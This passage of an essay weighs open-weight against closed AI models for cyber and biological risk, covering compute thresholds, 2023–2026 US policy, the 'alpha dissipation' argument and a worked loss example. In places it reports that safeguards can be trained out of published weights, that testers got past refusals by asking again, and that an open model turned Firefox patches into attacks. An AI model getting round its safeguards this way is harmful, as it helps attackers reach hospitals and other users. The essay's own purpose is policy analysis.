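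The threshold would be hard to keep in the right place. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning research team, objected that "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch", so small companies would eventually cross a fixed threshold without the staff to handle compliance. Mowshowitz had the opposite worry, that as training methods improve, 10^26 operations will produce a more capable and perhaps more dangerous model, so regulators might have to lower the threshold. Jim Fan of Nvidia pointed out that a small image-recognition model mounted on an armed robot could kill people while using a tiny fraction of that computing power. His example shows that a threshold can't replace rules about weapons, but it isn't an argument against having both. Ng and Mowshowitz raise the bigger difficulty, because someone would have to keep revising the number, and companies would lobby over every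 revision.

### The executive order and the 2026 accord

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 was much milder than a licence. Most of it directed government agencies. According to *The AI Executive Order*, a client guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the order also required companies that develop especially powerful models or acquire especially powerful computing clusters to report on matters including their training plans, their safety tests and how they protected their weights. They didn't need permission to train or release anything. Hammond noted that no company had yet trained a model above the threshold.

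Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* nevertheless called the order "a clear case of regulatory capture". Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* reported that the order gave AI companies the guardrails they had asked for, which is consistent with that charge. But Bindu Reddy, who runs an AI company and disliked the order, thought that, if anything, it wasn't good for OpenAI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who favour openness in AI, thought it was on balance good news for their side, partly because it contained no licensing. In a discussion under Mowshowitz's *On the Executive Order* (2023), one reader thought the 10^26 threshold was far too high. Mowshowitz replied that a much lower figure would have affected more than the major laboratories and provoked a worse reaction.

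The more reasonable critics worried about what would come next, arguing that regulations start small and only ever grow. Mowshowitz agreed that this often happens. This order didn't grow, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. California reused the order's threshold of 10^26 in a transparency law of September 2025, which kept the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither measure required a licence to train a model. In June 2026 the federal government did impose a licence on access to particular models, and it applied to Anthropic, one of the largest developers.

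On 29 September 2026 Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the companies had until the end of that month to hire outside auditors. These commitments apply to large companies and not to start-ups, which is the opposite of what the simple capture argument predicts. The part of the argument about expertise and access fits the accord better, because a voluntary accord can contain only what the companies will accept.

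## His case for open models

In late February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone put the weights on BitTorrent, where anyone could download them. In the March 2023 Space, Masad called the leak "amazing" and Verdon praised the idea of a culture of "torrenting" models. Bayeslord was more cautious about the model itself. When Andreessen asked what would follow over the next twelve months, Bayeslord said he expected "some kind of gain" but that it was unclear how much LLaMA added to other models, according to diyhpl.us' transcript.

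That was too modest. Programmers had the smallest version running on laptops within days, and Stanford researchers trained it to follow instructions for less than $600. In July 2023 Meta itself published the weights of a successor, Llama 2. But most of Bayeslord's answer explained why anyone should want such models to spread. He called his reason "alpha dissipation".

### Alpha dissipation

Bayeslord pictured AI capability as a landscape. If companies keep their best models behind APIs, a few systems stand very high while ordinary people and "civilization infrastructure" stay low. He expected the steep slope between them to create "a lot of alpha" for anyone who worked out how to build a comparable system "for nefarious purposes". "Alpha" is investors' slang for profit above the market's, usually made by having something others lack. Here the advantage would presumably come from the victims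 having nothing similar to defend themselves with.

He argued that if models spread, society would adapt over time and a criminal with the same model would gain less from it. Applying his argument about complex systems to defence, he thought it "very obvious" that nobody could carry out this adaptation centrally. He concluded that developers had to push new capabilities into "every corner of civilization" so that everyone's abilities rose together.

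The argument works best where attackers and defenders can use the same tool. A bank, for example, can search its own software for flaws with the model a thief would use. The argument works badly where attackers can do harm without having a better model than defenders, since everyone in a city could have the same model and still be unable to stop a virus.

Bayeslord also had little to say about defenders who use closed models. A hospital can pay for access to one without seeing its weights, so he needed a reason to think that paid access isn't enough. Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) offers one. Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just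 as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse is to deny people the full model and let them use a narrow service built on it. Those who have the full model can retrain it, study its inner workings and use it to build better models, so their advantage over everyone else grows.

Howard expected that gap to attract the wrong people. Companies and governments could train their own model for perhaps $100 million, criminals could get the weights through bribery or blackmail, and ambitious people would seek jobs that gave them access to the full models. He preferred to regulate how people use AI and to protect places where it could do great damage, such as chemical laboratories. He was hopeful about open models because most people aren't malicious and far more experts could look for threats if they all had full access.

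The fact that most people mean well is less reassuring if a single attacker can do the damage, as Bostrom feared. Howard also thought AI could help identify what needed protecting, but admitted that securing every benchtop DNA printer, for example, would be "a big job". He believed there was time for it, citing an estimate that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, which now looks too low.

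Elizabeth Seger, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, questioned whether publishing weights helps ordinary people as much as its supporters suggest. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, she said that "democratizing AI" can mean letting more people use it, develop it, profit from it or decide how to govern it. Publishing weights mainly helps with development. A clinic with no engineers gets little from the weights and may gain more from an easy-to-use product. Seger also said that these aims can conflict, because the public, if given a real say, might vote against releasing a dangerous model. A report she led that year concluded that some future models might be too risky to release openly.

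### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a new model lets criminals break into organisations that haven't adapted to it. If *n* groups each steal *h* a month, and their victims stay exposed for *w* months, the loss is

*L* = *n* × *h* × *w*

If the developer publishes the weights, 20 groups start using the model at once, and each steals $10 million a month until the defenders adapt. If the developer shares the model with nobody, one group builds its own version after a year. Nobody is prepared, so that group steals $50 million a month. The defenders have had no such model to practise with, so they take two years to stop it. The developer could also keep the weights private but let defenders use the model from the first day, which gives them a year to prepare before the group appears.

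| What the developer does | Loss if defenders with access need 3 months to adapt | Loss if they need 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | $600 million | $2.4 billion |
| Shares the model with nobody | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Keeps the weights but gives defenders access | $0 | $0 |

Publishing a model is better than total secrecy only if defenders adapt in less than six months. That limit would be longer if the lone group stood to gain more. But giving only defenders access is better than publishing, however long they take to adapt, provided the company can tell defenders from criminals and nobody steals the weights in the meantime. Bayeslord's case therefore depends on that arrangement failing, either because the weights leak, as LLaMA's did, or because defenders can't get the help they need from a closed model.

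### Whether defenders can keep up

Events in 2026 gave his case some support. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI could not finish a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing. A refusal that stops a criminal can also stop a security engineer who asks the same question. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when agents that OpenAI was testing broke in.

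But defenders can also find and fix vulnerabilities with a closed model. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed 14 as high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Two organisations upgraded a large piece of infrastructure without anyone publishing Claude's weights, which counts against Bayeslord's claim that nobody could do such work centrally. Firefox is an easy case, though, since one organisation maintains it and most copies update themselves. Many hospitals and utilities run old equipment that they can't easily switch off to repair.

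Mozilla's code is public, so a fix can appear there before Firefox users receive it, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to do this. It produced working attacks against six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos makes the wider point that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, replies that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. He is right about defences that spread automatically, but someone still has to install the others.

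Safeguards would matter less if defenders were quick, but anyone with a model's weights can often train its safeguards away. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, adds that developers can no longer monitor or ban users once the weights are released. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

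Closed models also give dangerous help. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of prompts that bypassed the safeguards of models from xAI and Google. A company can fix a closed model after such a discovery, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. This poses a problem for Bayeslord's argument, because he trusted adaptation more than planning.

In late October 2026, the prominent open-model researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws. He described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks "started to materialize", but he also read reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working, because people were busy making repairs. It is unclear from the disclosures how much of the danger came from open models, but they suggest that the adaptation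 Bayeslord hoped for is slow and expensive.

### Buterin's defensive alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shared Bayeslord's worry about concentrated power but did not trust that defenders would catch up. In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he called his view d/acc, where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic. He feared that one company or government could control the most powerful AI, and also took seriously the risk that AI could kill everyone.

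Buterin's answer was to choose which technologies to speed up. He wanted more work on things that make defence easier without putting anyone in charge, such as cleaner indoor air to slow pandemics and software that programmers can prove free of certain flaws. Doing this work before a dangerous model arrives would shorten the defenders' delay in the worked example. Bayeslord wanted to spread general capability and expected defences to follow. Building defences first, as Buterin proposed, seems safer, but someone has to judge which inventions favour defence, and many AI models help both attackers and defenders.

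d/acc is also compatible with controls that e/acc's founders would have hated. In January 2025 Buterin supported legal liability for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he was willing to consider a way of cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

### His forecast about scale

Shortly before Andreessen asked about LLaMA, Bayeslord predicted that if the gains from scale ran out fairly soon, there would be plenty of spare computing power and AI use would become much more widespread. If the next big improvement needed far more computing power, he expected centralization to intensify "over the next couple of years".

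He was referring to scaling laws, the regular way in which language models improve as developers make them bigger. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a model's prediction error *L* falls with the computing power *C* used to train it roughly as

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

On that curve, cutting the error by a tenth takes about eight times as much computing power. If improvement keeps depending on such increases, few organisations can afford to lead, so the forecast was reasonable.

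Yet developers kept scaling up, and open-weight models stayed close behind the leading closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index of tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

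In hacking, the gap is wider. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimate that GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by six to seven months. In July, AISI had found that earlier open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A single test can give a very different impression. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed them at developing attacks.

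Bayeslord's forecast had no numbers, so it is hard to score. A few companies still lead, as he expected if scaling continued, but the field is much less centralized than his reasoning implied. He seems to have overlooked how cheaply others can follow the leaders. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one, which takes far less computing power than starting from scratch. If open-weight developers rely heavily on distillation, the spread of capability he wanted depends partly on the closed laboratories he distrusted.

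A three-month lag also overstates how quickly ordinary people benefit, since the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the leading ones within a year or less. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before criminals get similar abilities without safeguards. Bayeslord wanted to eliminate the lag, but a lag of several months may be what makes wide release tolerable.

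### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. American officials reportedly considered banning companies in the United States from using Chinese open-weight models. Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026) reported that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an American model. Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning officials about powerful open-weight models, and that David Sacks, another administration adviser, saw a danger of regulatory capture.

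Twenty-five companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July, a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Andreessen's firm and Masad's Replit. They admitted the loss of control but argued that, because attackers already use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". They also warned that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

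This is very close to alpha dissipation, and two of the signing companies belonged to men who had heard Bayeslord explain it in 2023. He was not necessarily the source, since Howard and many computer security experts had made similar arguments. He also has no known datable statement about the dispute. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that by 2 August the letter had 235 signers, including OpenAI.

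Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the signers had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open-weight models, and Replit can build its products more cheaply on those models. Those interests are a reason to check the argument about defenders, but they don't refute it.

Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a company statement. He opposed a ban, arguing that criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses and that a ban would mostly protect American AI companies from competition. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus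 into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

Amodei wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop large-scale distillation. His position on testing is more convincing than either a ban or a blanket promise that openness is safe, but he didn't say what should happen to a model that fails. If the developer can't release it, the test works much like a licence. Testing would also have to include China, as Amodei acknowledged. And a test before release can measure what a model can do, but not how quickly hospitals will adapt to it.

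In August Z.ai tried a compromise without waiting for a law. Axios reports that the company judged GLM-5.3 so good at hacking that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. That resembles the best arrangement in the worked example, except that the defenders' head start was two weeks instead of a year. By the end of October Ament and colleagues had used the model to turn Firefox patches into attacks.
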